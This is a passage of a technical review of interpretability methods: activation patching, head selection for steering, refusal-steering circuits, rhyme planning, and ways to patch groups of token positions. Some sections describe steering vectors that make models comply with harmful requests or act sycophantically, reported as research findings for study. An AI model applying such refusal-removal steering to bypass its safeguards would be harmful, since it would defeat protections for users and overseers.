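where $z_h$ and $z'_h$ are the head's outputs for the original and contrasting prompts. The third variant, called knockout, disables a head instead of giving it the output from the other prompt. For comparison, they also chose heads at random and by linear probes, which favour heads whose activations best distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

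### Steering with the chosen heads

To test the rankings, the researchers steered the model in three ways, changing its internal states while it wrote a new reply. Difference steering takes the difference between each chosen head's average outputs for the two kinds of prompt, multiplies it by a steering factor, and adds the result to the head's output. Mean steering replaces the head's output with its scaled average for the contrasting prompts. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small change to the head's output on examples of the desired replies.

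Another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged the results. A reply counted as a success only if it received the highest score for the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. The judge agreed with one human annotator in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the question. For refusal, the judge assessed only whether the new reply was more hesitant than the old one, so a reply that hesitated and then answered could still count.

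The table shows average success over 120 settings, which combine ten steering factors with twelve proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%. The first row averages over all models, behaviours and steering methods, and each of the other rows is an individual case.

| Case | Patching | Gradient | Knockout | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases | 40% | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |
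| Verse, Qwen, difference steering | 28% | 30% | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| Verse, Qwen, mean steering | 20% | 18% | 8% | 45% | 10% |
| Verse, SOLAR, difference steering | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Verse, SOLAR, mean steering | 13% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 5% |
| Refusal, OLMo, difference steering | 55% | 55% | 41% | 58% | 28% |
| Sycophancy, SOLAR, mean steering | 46% | 44% | 11% | 61% | 39% |

On average, patching beat probes by six percentage points, and the gradient estimate did as well as patching with much less compute. Knockouts were no better than a random choice. But results varied a lot between cases. For verse in Qwen and SOLAR, the heads chosen by patching worked better for difference steering, while those chosen by probes worked better for mean steering. Each method's ranking was the same in both tests, so the best heads for verse depend partly on how the researcher intervenes on them.

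These averages also depend on how many settings work, so a method with a low average can still work well at its best setting. In Qwen, mean steering towards verse succeeded in 98% of cases with a steering factor of 9 and the 7% of heads that the gradient method ranked highest, but it averaged 18% because most other settings failed. A researcher who can tune the settings may therefore care little about the 45% average for probes.

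Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report extremely small p-values for their method's overall advantage over probes and random choice, but the calculation treats 3,240 settings as independent comparisons. There are only 27 combinations of model, behaviour and steering method, and results for neighbouring settings are probably very similar. They also tested each combination separately against both baselines, which gives 18 comparisons for each steering method. The method had three chances to win each comparison because they tested three variants of it. At least one variant was significantly better in 94% of comparisons with difference steering, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT.

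These results come from the first version of February 2026, which concludes that the method beats probes and random choice across all three behaviours. The abstract of the April 2026 revision makes the narrower claim that the method has an advantage over probes when steering a sparse set of heads.

### When the choice of heads hardly matters

Steering a random 3% of heads achieved 100% success on the haiku task. For some models and behaviours, steering all the heads at once, without a scaling factor, worked about as well as steering selected heads. Being able to control a behaviour through a few heads therefore does not show that the behaviour depends on them. Hase and colleagues found a similar gap between locating a fact and editing it.

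The variants that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A small set probably needs a larger steering factor to have the same effect, which may push those heads' outputs far outside their usual range. Steering all heads with a factor of 1 was highly successful and caused little loss on MMLU, though steering all heads sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant.

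The selected heads were also tested on prompts from other datasets, with success rates of 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The low rate for sycophancy would make sense if the haiku pairs had isolated the user's opinion of a poem rather than a general tendency to flatter.

### Patching whole replies to explain refusal steering

Another group of researchers patched activations across whole replies to find out how steering works inside a model. They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding a certain vector to the residual stream at every token position of one layer makes these models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes them comply with harmful ones.

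In their patching experiments, the researchers used the steered run as the clean run and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. Both runs read the same fixed reply. At each position, the researchers compared the two runs' most likely next tokens. They skipped positions where these tokens matched, and elsewhere they measured the logit difference between them. They then used a gradient method to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to this difference over all the remaining positions.

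In Gemma, the two runs disagreed at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, or 26%. The researchers also tried a metric based on the whole predicted distribution, keeping only positions where the two distributions were very different. This left 1.6% of positions, but the resulting circuits were only slightly less faithful. A small share of the tokens may contain most of the information needed to find a circuit for refusal.

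Circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections after the steered layer reached at least 85% faithfulness. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared three steering vectors: the difference between average states for harmful and harmless prompts, a vector trained to produce the desired replies, and a vector trained to make desired replies more likely relative to undesired ones. A circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice as large did poorly.

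This agreement results partly from the experiment's design. The researchers added all three vectors at the layer that worked best for the first one. They also trained the other two on compliant replies to harmful requests, which they generated using the first vector. Vectors obtained independently might use more varied circuits.

Two circuits can also seem interchangeable when a researcher records only whether the model refuses, even if they produce different refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused.

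Estimates of how concentrated the mechanism is also depend on the unit counted. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* counts attention and feed-forward components instead of connections. In four models, steering 28% to 48% of the components before the steering point kept 88% to 101% of the full effect, and steering only the excluded components largely failed. Neither count measures how many token positions are involved.

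### Why freezing attention cost so little

The study that compared the three vectors also tested whether steering changes which positions attention heads attend to. At each generation step, the steered model used the attention weights from an unsteered run on the same text. Freezing attention in this way reduced steering success by 8.83 percentage points on average, with losses between 3 and 15 points. Freezing the value vectors, which carry the information the heads read from each position, reduced it by 64 points.

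It may seem to follow that position hardly matters for refusal. But the small loss is partly a consequence of adding the same vector everywhere. If steering adds the same amount $c$ to what a head reads at every position, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(v_j + c) = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j + c$$

because the attention weights add up to one. The head passes on the full $c$ wherever it looks. (In a real model, a normalization step scales $c$ somewhat differently at each position.) When a model refuses without steering, the relevant information may start at a few words of the request, and then the attention weights determine whether it reaches the reply. To find out how much they matter there, one would have to freeze attention while patching between a harmful and a harmless request.

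### One fixed text or all possible texts

Both methods score text that is already written. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, distinguishes this from measuring what a patch does to all the replies a model could write. Let $P$ be the normal model, $\tilde P$ the patched one, and $t^*$ a fixed reply of $n$ tokens. Sun's next-token metric adds up the change in the prediction at each step of that reply:

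$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i}) \,\|\, \tilde P(t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i})\big)$$

The joint-token metric compares the probabilities of all possible replies of this length:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(t_1 \ldots t_n \mid p) \,\|\, \tilde P(t_1 \ldots t_n \mid p)\big)$$

This is also a sum over steps, but each term is an average over all the beginnings the normal model might have written, weighted by their probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the third step alone has 2.5 billion possible beginnings, so researchers have to estimate the metric from samples. The next-token metric needs only one text and is exact for that text.

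The two metrics can give different results for the same patch. Suppose a patch changes only what the model writes after "Sorry". If the fixed reply begins with "Sure", the next-token metric is zero, but the joint metric is nonzero whenever the normal model has some chance of starting with "Sorry".

Generative Causal Mediation scores a head using the probabilities of only two whole replies. A head could make verse more likely in general without making the poem in the test more likely. It could also raise that poem's score by making its subject or opening phrase more likely. Averaging over 50 pairs reduces these errors, except those that recur across pairs, such as errors from a stock phrase that begins most refusals.

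### What the sum over tokens hides

The early tokens of a fixed reply also reveal its style. After two lines of a poem, the model will probably predict a third, even if the prompt was a request for prose. A head that carries the instruction to write verse may then affect mainly the first line, and the rest of the poem may add little to its score. Refusal may also be concentrated near the start. Researchers studying refusal steering found that training a vector on the first 64 tokens of each reply worked much better than training on all 512, and they suggest this is because refusals usually appear early.

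Because the score sums shifts across the response's tokens, a score of 15 could come from 128 small shifts or from one large shift at the first token. Shifts in opposite directions cancel, so a head that pushes the output towards verse at line breaks and towards prose elsewhere could score zero. The sum also does not show which input positions a head got the information from. Patching heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination.

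Researchers could recover part of this information with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes a log-probability for every token of both replies. A plot of the running total of each head's effect along the reply would show whether the effect builds up steadily or comes from the opening words. Researchers would have to patch the head's output at separate groups of positions to find where in the prompt the effect originates.

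## Requests, preferences and plans: information that gathers near one token

When the next token is the answer, models often gather the information they need at one position, and a patch there can change the answer. A tendency towards verse or refusal, by contrast, can build up over a whole reply. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) replaced a single vector and made language models answer one prompt's question about another prompt's story. Studies of choices and rhymes have also found positions where information gathers, but it gathers less completely, and most models don't gather rhyme information this way.

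### One prompt's question, another prompt's story

Variengien and Winsor studied retrieval, in which a prompt contains a context and a request for one item from it. They built 15 retrieval tasks, from questions about short stories to translation and code. Within a task, every request makes sense for every context, so they could combine the two freely.

Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the second asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers copied the residual stream at one layer from the last token of the first prompt to the last token of the second, then let the model finish. In Pythia-2.8b, the answer depended on which layer they patched.

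| Layer of the patch | Answer in this example | What the patch transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The question |
| After 27 | Valencia | The finished answer |

The first prompt never mentions Paris, so the vector copied at layer 16 can't have contained that answer. It must have contained the request for a city, which the model then applied to Bob's story. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. Most patching experiments can't separate a question from its answer because both come from the same prompt.

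One position is enough because of how attention looks things up. The model produces its answer at the last position, which we can call $n$. A head there compares a query vector $q_n$, computed from the state at that position, with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$ in the prompt:

$$A_{nj} = \frac{e^{\,q_n \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_n \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The patch changes the query, while the keys still come from Bob's story. If the patch comes too early, later layers fetch the original request from the question's tokens. If it comes too late, the heads have already retrieved "Valencia".

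Only the request gathers at the last token, while the story stays spread over its own tokens until later heads read it. Patching the last position is equivalent to doing the reverse patch on all the other positions. So by layer 16 those other positions together supply the story, and the question hardly matters there, even though its tokens are still among them.

They suspect that the model builds the request over several layers at the question's own tokens, and that attention then moves it to the last token. That would make the last token a relay position, but they did not patch the question's tokens to check. Accuracy for the mixed answer jumped from 0% to 100% of its normal level between layers 14 and 15. Because accuracy is all-or-nothing, the request may have arrived more gradually.

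### How general request-patching is

The experiment covered 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Variengien and Winsor kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally assigns to a correct answer. Every task requires a single attribute as a one-token answer, so the results don't show whether a more complicated request would also fit into one state.

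The copied state does not seem to depend on a particular story. In one test, the researchers added distracting text to the stories by repeating a Russian sentence that named a different city seven times. Pythia-12b then gave the right city in only 15.5% of cases. Patching in the last-token state from a single undisturbed prompt, the same one for all the stories, raised this to 97.5%.

The main exception was a simple copying task, in which the model must repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Request-patching worked poorly on this task in large models. Variengien and Winsor hypothesize that large models have enough heads to carry the request forward and look up the answer in the same layers, several times in parallel. If so, no layer would contain the finished request without part of the answer.

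Information that gathers at one position can still be spread across many components. In Pythia-2.8b, the components that contributed most directly to the right answer varied from prompt to prompt, with an average overlap of 18%. Repeated measurements on the same prompts overlapped by 83%, so noise explains little of the variation. Some heads contributed only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco.

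The request does more than direct attention. The researchers set every head's attention weights over the story to the values they would have had if the prompt had asked the new question. The right answer to that question then had an average probability of 14%, compared with 69% after request-patching. They suspect that late feed-forward layers can still detect the original question and suppress the new answer.

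### A preference between two turns

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* looks for the point where Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, chooses between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. Many of the study's 4,588 prompts include a time horizon, from seconds to centuries. The researchers recorded the model's states at the four tokens between the user's turn and the assistant's: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant".

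They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. At the first of the four tokens, the states were ordered by time horizon, but the states that led to early choices overlapped with those that led to late choices. The two groups separated over the next tokens and were clearly distinct at "assistant". The researchers conclude that attention turns the horizon into a preference there, mainly in layers 18 to 24.

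These plots are descriptive, as the researchers acknowledge, and the preference could already exist at the first token along a direction with less variation. Some of the separation also appears too early to reflect a decision made in layers 18 to 24. The groups were separate from the early layers onward at "assistant", and even in the first layer at the line break after it. A state in the first layer contains only what one layer can read from the raw tokens.

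The separation may partly come from a surface difference between the prompts, such as the order of the options. In a related test with horizons of one to five years, that order largely determined what the model chose. To test whether the four tokens carry the preference, one could patch them between prompts that have the same option order but lead to different choices.

The study includes a causal test by position, on one pair of prompts. One prompt had a sentence with an eight-month deadline, which made the model choose the earlier reward. Restoring clean states had the largest effect around the start of the reply, where the model's choice appears. Corrupting clean states had the largest effect at the deadline's tokens. The researchers infer that the model stores the deadline in one place and reads it in another. But the other prompt had no deadline sentence, so the corrupted states came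 from a different part of the text, and some of the effect may be damage from inserting mismatched states.

### The last position and all 34

Another experiment in the same study has better controls, though it tests how the model classifies goals rather than what it prefers. Each prompt describes a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. The researchers used 160 pairs of 34-token prompts, all of which the model classified correctly.

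Patching the residual stream one position at a time showed information passing in stages to later tokens. In the early layers, the effect was at the words that describe the goal. From about layer 12, it also appeared at the words "short-term or long-term". Restoring the last token had no detectable effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 26, patching had an effect at both "short-term or long-term" and the last token, and by layer 27, restoring the last token recovered about 80% of the logit difference.

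The researchers then patched the attention and feed-forward outputs of each layer separately, first at the last token and then at all 34 positions together. The table lists the layers with the strongest effects. It leaves out the first layer, whose outputs mostly reflect which words are in the prompt.

| Component | Last position only | All 34 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 24, 26, 30, 21 | 24, 26, 30, 18, followed by 21 and 19 |
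| Feed-forward | 27, 28, 31 | 18, 8, 10, 27, 9, 11 |

Replacing the whole residual stream at every position reproduces the clean run whatever the model has learned. Replacing one component's output everywhere does not, because that output is only one term in a sum. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ before a layer, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, patching attention at all positions gives

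$$x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{corrupted}} + a_i^{\text{clean}} + m_i$$

Everything that earlier layers wrote stays corrupted, and the model recomputes $m_i$ from the mixture. Recovery can therefore range from none to complete. It measures how much this layer's attention adds to the difference between the two runs, but doesn't show at which positions.

The clearest addition in the right-hand column is attention in layer 18. It may make small contributions at several positions, but the relay could also explain much of the contrast between the columns. If patching the last token's whole state has no effect before layer 20, patching one earlier component there is unlikely to have one either. The left-hand column could therefore list only later layers, even if each earlier component acted at just one or two tokens. The researchers had also patched each position separately, so they could compare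 the sum of the single-position effects for layer 18 with the joint effect.

The feed-forward group in layers 8 to 11 may have little to do with time. Long-term goals often contained words such as "top" or "professional", and feed-forward layers at those tokens could be adding general information about careers, much as they add facts about a landmark at its name. This group did not appear in the experiments on reward choices, where the feed-forward parts of layers 31 and 35 ranked highest, along with attention in layers 21 and 24. Attention in layer 24 was important in both tasks, but the important feed-forward layers differed.

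### Where a rhyme is stored

Information about a request or a classification has to reach the last token because the answer comes next. But after the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model writes several words before it needs one that rhymes. It could prepare the rhyme at the line break, or it could attend back to "fright" as it writes each new word.

*Where's the Plan?* tested this with five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". The researchers replaced the states in all layers at one token with those from the other prompt in the pair. They counted how often the new line rhymed with the other prompt's word, using 100 completions for each rate.

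| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
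| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The first column of percentages shows how often each model rhymes with the other word at all. It reveals little about where the rhyme is stored, because replacing the last word's states in every layer amounts to changing the word in the prompt. The second column is more informative because the original word is still in the prompt and later tokens can still attend to it. Gemma-3 27B was the only model in which the line break usually overrode the original word.

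Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers this happens. In Gemma-3 27B, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. That peak was measured on only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% interval is 48% to 78%. The comma just before the line break had almost no effect, so the information does not collect at punctuation in general.

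Even here, no single attention head had a measurable effect when the researchers patched its output at the line break. They ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three together did almost nothing, while patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter test, which transferred only what these heads read from the last word, changed it in 57%, which is 90% of the peak rate from patching the full state. The jump from three to five heads may partly reflect the measure, which is all-or-nothing and counts only completed rhymes.

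### Probes that find a plan and patches that don't

The same study trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's states at either the line break or the first word of the new line. In the largest model of each family, the probes at the line break predicted the word clearly better. Yet patching the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B changed almost no rhymes.

A probe at the line break can predict the second rhyme word even if the model has not planned it. The two rhyme words sound alike, so a state that only records "fright" makes "night" easier to predict. The line break will pick up some of that information if it attends to the last word for any reason, whether or not later tokens use it.

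Patching the line break alone could miss a redundant copy of the rhyme there, since the last word still supplies the original rhyme. Patching only the last word tests for such a copy. When the researchers did this at single layers in the middle of these two models, the line break had already had many layers in which to collect the original rhyme, but the models still usually followed the patched word. At those layers, the line break was therefore neither necessary for the original rhyme nor enough to preserve it. It may still shift the probabilities slightly, which a count of finished rhymes would not show.

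A model that has no plan at the line break may still plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters towards a different rhyme by adding a vector at one token. Steering changed more than the final word. For example, Gemma-2 9B replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure this, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word again. It chose a word with the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme in unsteered lines, so the model had evidently chosen the earlier words of the second line to prepare for the new rhyme. This worked when they steered at the first line's last word, even in models where steering at the line break had little effect. Such a model can therefore prepare a rhyme while still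 reading it from the first line's last word.

Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B, and even there it was somewhat weaker than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues conjecture that some information reaches later tokens directly from the last word rather than through the line break. In Gemma-2 9B, two heads that attend to both tokens accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. This supports the conjecture, because these heads could combine a changed line break with an unchanged last word.

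### What may decide whether information gathers

Whether information gathers near one token probably depends most on the position of the answer. A model computes its next token from the final state at the last position, so the information that determines that token must reach that position by the last layer. Rhyme information doesn't have to gather at a line break in the middle of a poem, because every later token can attend to the original rhyme word. This would explain why request-patching works in models as small as GPT-2 small, while most of the much larger models never move rhyme information to the line break.

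The order of the prompt can matter too. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. When the question followed the list, the request gathered at the end of the prompt, in the query vectors of certain attention heads. Patching one head often had too little effect, but patching 79 heads together made the model apply the request to a different list in 86% of cases. When the question came before the list, patching these heads almost never worked.

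When the question comes before the items, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the one that fits. To test for such marks, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' states so that only one item's state came from a run in which that item was the right answer. They also patched in a different request at the end of the prompt, in early to middle layers. The model chose the marked item, although it fitted neither the original request nor the new one. The decisive information was therefore at the item and had not yet gathered at the end of the prompt.

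Order does not always have this effect. In one of Variengien and Winsor's tasks, the question came before the story, and request-patching still worked. This may be because they copied the whole state at the last token, which transfers more than the query vectors of selected heads. The model may also be less likely to mark items in a story than in a list. Running both kinds of patch on the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

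The type of question matters even when the order is fixed. Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the heads they had identified for each task from reading the list at the last token. Accuracy at selecting an item fell from 100% to 22.5%, but accuracy at counting matching items fell only to 89.8%, and at checking whether any matched only to 98.6%, so the model evidently has other ways to count and check.

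Model size alone does not explain the results for rhymes. The line break mattered in Gemma-2 9B but not in Gemma-3 12B or Llama-3 70B. Differences in architecture or training may be responsible, but neither study of rhymes identifies the cause.

Whether information gathers near one token may also depend on how much of it there is, though this is conjecture. A request for a city selects one of a few familiar attributes, but an arbitrary rule learned from examples may need more than one state. The weaker last-token patches for such rules in LLaMA-7B suggest this. Request-patching could test the idea with questions that combine one, two or three conditions about the same story. If capacity is the limit, a patch at a single token should transfer a smaller share of the conditions as more are added, while a joint patch that includes the question's tokens should still transfer them all.

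## Choosing which positions to patch together

The effect of patching a single position varies greatly between behaviours. The percentages in the table below come from different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Behaviour | One position | A group | Form of spread that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | 47% recovery at the subject's last token | All other positions together account for the remaining 53% | Partly gathered; the rest is unclear |
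| Judging sentiment | No separate measurement | Words 38%, commas 37%, both 75% | Additive, with attention frozen |
| Inferring a task from examples | 0% transfer from an example token | 10% with ten output tokens, 90% with all 19 or so | Threshold, or additive with an all-or-nothing score |
| Naming a colour in an image | Last token flips 0% to 1% of answers | Image tokens flip 51% to 84% | Unclear; possibly redundant within an object |
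| Reasoning in writing | One state can restart the reasoning but hardly helps a direct answer | A hint's effect grows over many sentences | Gradual; small and moderate steps look alike |
| Keeping a style over a long reply | No test by position | Sets of attention heads change the behaviour | Unknown for positions |
| Requests, preferences and plans | Last token usually transfers a request; a line break rarely transfers a rhyme | Rarely necessary for requests | Gathered for requests, mostly not for rhymes |

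Most entries in the last column are tentative because the researchers measured only one or two sets of positions. Telling the four forms of spread apart requires comparing sets of many sizes, but a long prompt has too many possible sets to test them all. A practical procedure is to patch large groups first and split only those that have an effect.

### Grouping positions by role

With a prompt of 200 tokens and a model of 32 layers, patching every position separately at each layer takes 6,400 passes per pair of prompts. Sorting the tokens into eight groups and patching each group as a unit reduces this to 256. It also reveals effects that appear only when several positions in a group are patched together.

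Grouping tokens by role usually makes more sense than grouping them by position. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option starts with a marker token, where the model computes the option's score, followed by a short name and a description. The paper sorted the tokens into markers, names, descriptions, the question and the text. These groups mean the same thing in every prompt, so one can average results over prompts of different lengths. Blocks of 25 consecutive tokens would mix names with parts of descriptions.

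The groups should cover the whole prompt, with an extra group for leftover tokens if necessary. Patching all the groups together in the residual stream must then give 100% recovery. Punctuation and template tokens should have their own groups, since two commas turned out to carry as much sentiment as the words before them. The groups should also be fixed before looking at any results, because positions chosen for having the largest effects on some prompts will look effective on those same prompts partly by chance.

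### Each group alone, and everything else

The next step is to patch each group alone, then everything except that group, in both the denoising and noising directions. That makes four tests per group, but for the residual stream at one layer they give only two different results, because denoising a group leaves the layer in the same state as noising all the other positions. Eight groups and 32 layers therefore take 512 passes instead of 1,024. For the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer, all four tests can give different results, because the rest of the residual stream comes from a different run in each direction.

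| Recovery from the group alone | Recovery from everything else | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The group carries the information |
| Low | High | The group adds little to what the other positions supply |
| High | High | The group and the other positions hold redundant copies |
| Low | Low | The model needs both |

The two recoveries often take intermediate values, and their sum then helps to interpret them. A sum of about 100% indicates that the group and the remaining positions contribute additively. A larger sum indicates redundancy, and a smaller one indicates that each depends on the other.

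This test can fail under threshold spread. Suppose five positions each carry a copy of the same bit, the output follows the majority, and the positions are split into groups of two, two and one. Patching any one group recovers 0%, because a majority requires three copies. Patching all the positions outside that group recovers 100%, since they include at least three copies. Each group therefore seems to add nothing, although the three groups together determine the answer.

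If every group looks dispensable in this way, the researcher has to patch combinations of groups. Eight groups have 256 combinations, so trying all of them at one layer takes no more runs than patching each group alone at 32 layers.

### Following a group through the layers

Repeating the group patches at every layer shows when information leaves a group. Khan and colleagues created a conflict by moving each option's name to the next option's description. Laya was right 90% of the time on the original questions. On the altered ones, it chose the option with the right description only 27% of the time, mostly because it chose by name instead. They then copied states from the original run into the altered run and measured how much this restored the right option's lead over its strongest competitor.

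| Patch after layer | Names | Markers | Names, markers and descriptions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93% | 4% | 89% |
| 15 | 90% | 41% | 95% |
| 16 | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 17% | 97% | 100% |
| 24 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle layers, the markers take in information from the names and relay it. A researcher who patched only the names at layer 24 would conclude that names don't matter, and one who patched only the markers at layer 12 would conclude the same about markers. The descriptions, the question and the text each recovered at most 5% at any layer when patched by itself.

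The table also shows redundancy that lasts for only a few layers. At layer 16, the separate effects of patching names and markers add up to 146%, but patching both together recovers only 100%. Clean markers already contain most of the information the model uses from the names, and if the markers are still corrupted, later layers can partly correct them using the clean names. At layer 12, the separate effects add up to 97%, close to the joint effect. The way information is spread across positions can therefore change within a few layers, so a response curve or an interaction measured at one layer describes only that layer.

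Khan and colleagues wrote down in advance their prediction that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers. But when they blocked attention from the markers to the names, the strongest effects came from layers 14 to 19. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 lowered the share of answers that followed the misplaced name from 67% to 16%. If they had patched only where they expected an effect, they would have missed the change from names to markers.

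In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) altered parts of a prompt, then patched clean states into the altered and unaltered positions separately. Their main small model, which continues number sequences, has ten attention layers and no feed-forward layers. At its first layer, patching an altered position had about 20 times the effect of patching an unaltered one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the unaltered positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the position that predicts the next number. The five pretrained language models they tested showed the same general pattern.

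The start and end of this pattern are almost inevitable. Unaltered tokens start with the same vectors in both runs, so patching them can have little effect at first. At the end, the model predicts the next number from a single position. The middle is more informative. There, patching unaltered positions came to have more effect than patching the altered ones, even when Garg and Beck left the prediction position out of the comparison. Some of the information therefore passed through intermediate positions.

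Their measure is the average absolute change in the right answer's logit per patched position, so it doesn't show each group's total effect. If 10% of the positions are altered and each has 20 times the effect of an unaltered one, the altered group's total effect is about twice as large, assuming the effects add up. Because the change is absolute, the measure also doesn't distinguish patches that lower the right answer's logit from those that raise it.

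In vision-language models, patching at a single layer can miss an effect that a sweep across layers reveals. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the text tokens at one layer per model and flipped at most 2% of answers. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) patched image tokens, other prompt tokens and the answer position in successive bands of layers. In Gemma-3-12B, patching only the other prompt tokens in the most effective band recovered 60% of the gap and reversed up to 71% of the answers that had followed the image. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast shows why a weak result at one layer is not enough to dismiss a group of positions.

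### Patching random sets of growing size

When a group has a large joint effect at some layer, one can find out how many of its positions are necessary by patching random subsets of increasing size and plotting recovery against the number of positions patched. A straight line suggests additive spread. A jump at the start suggests redundant spread, a jump near the end suggests conjunctive spread, and a jump in the middle suggests a threshold. For a group of 20 positions, ten random sets at each of seven sizes take 70 passes per layer, so it makes sense to do this only at layers where patching the whole group had a large effect.

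The sizes of the patched sets have to cover the whole range. Cheng and Zhang tested no sizes between 10 and about 19 output positions, so the jump in their curve could be near the middle or at the very end. The measure should also be continuous, such as the logit difference, because an all-or-nothing score can create a jump by itself.

An average curve can be misleading even with the right set sizes and a continuous measure. Suppose only one of the 20 positions carries the information. A random set of ten includes that position half the time, so the average recovery is 50%. If the information is instead spread additively over all 20 positions, the average is also 50%, and the two curves are the same straight line at every size. Plotting the individual sets separates the two cases, because with one decisive position each set recovers either 0% or 100%, while with additive spread each set of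 ten recovers about 50%.

The same problem affects curved lines. If the model needs two particular positions out of 20, a random set of ten contains both in 24% of cases, so the average curve rises late. If either position is enough, a random set of ten contains at least one of them in 76% of cases, so the curve rises early. In both cases the other 18 positions are irrelevant, though the curve might suggest that all 20 matter.

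To find out which positions matter, one can compare the sets that contain a position with those that don't. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call this subsampling. The estimated effect of position $i$ is

$$\hat{I}(i) = \bar{R}(\text{sets with } i) - \bar{R}(\text{sets without } i)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average recovery. Every pass contributes to the estimate for every position, so a hundred passes can give a rough ranking of the whole group.

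Kramár and colleagues prove that if positions don't interact, the estimate equals the single-patch effect apart from sampling noise. If they do interact, the estimate depends on set size. Let $p$ be the probability that a set includes any given position. For five copies under majority spread, a position decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other four are clean, so its expected effect is $6p^2(1-p)^2$. This is 4.9% at $p = 0.1$ and 37.5% at $p = 0.5$. Small sets are therefore better for estimating what a position does alone, and sets of about half the group are better for finding a threshold near the middle.

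### Shares and interactions

Researchers often want one number for each position's contribution. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the contribution over all orders in which one could add the positions. For $n$ positions,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[R(B_i \cup \{i\}) - R(B_i)\big]$$

where $B_i$ is the set of positions that come before $i$ in a given order. The values of all positions always add up to the recovery from patching all of them together.

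This makes the Shapley value a fair way to divide an effect, but it can't show how the positions combine. In the example with five copies of one bit, every position gets 20% under all four forms of spread. Under additive spread, each position adds 20% whenever it joins. Under redundant spread, the position that comes first adds 100% and the others add nothing. Each position comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its average is 20%. The same argument applies to the third position in the order under majority spread, and to the fifth under conjunctive spread. A position with a 20% share might therefore recover everything when patched alone, or have no effect when patched alone in either direction.

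Interactions do distinguish the forms. The simplest measure is how much a pair of positions does beyond the sum of its members:

$$I(i,j) = R(i,j) - R(i) - R(j)$$

For the five copies, this is 0 under additive spread (40% − 20% − 20%) and −100% under redundant spread (100% − 100% − 100%). But it is also 0 under conjunctive and majority spread, because two clean copies do no more there than one. A pair can only reveal those forms if some other positions are already clean. With a set $B$ of clean positions as the background, the interaction becomes

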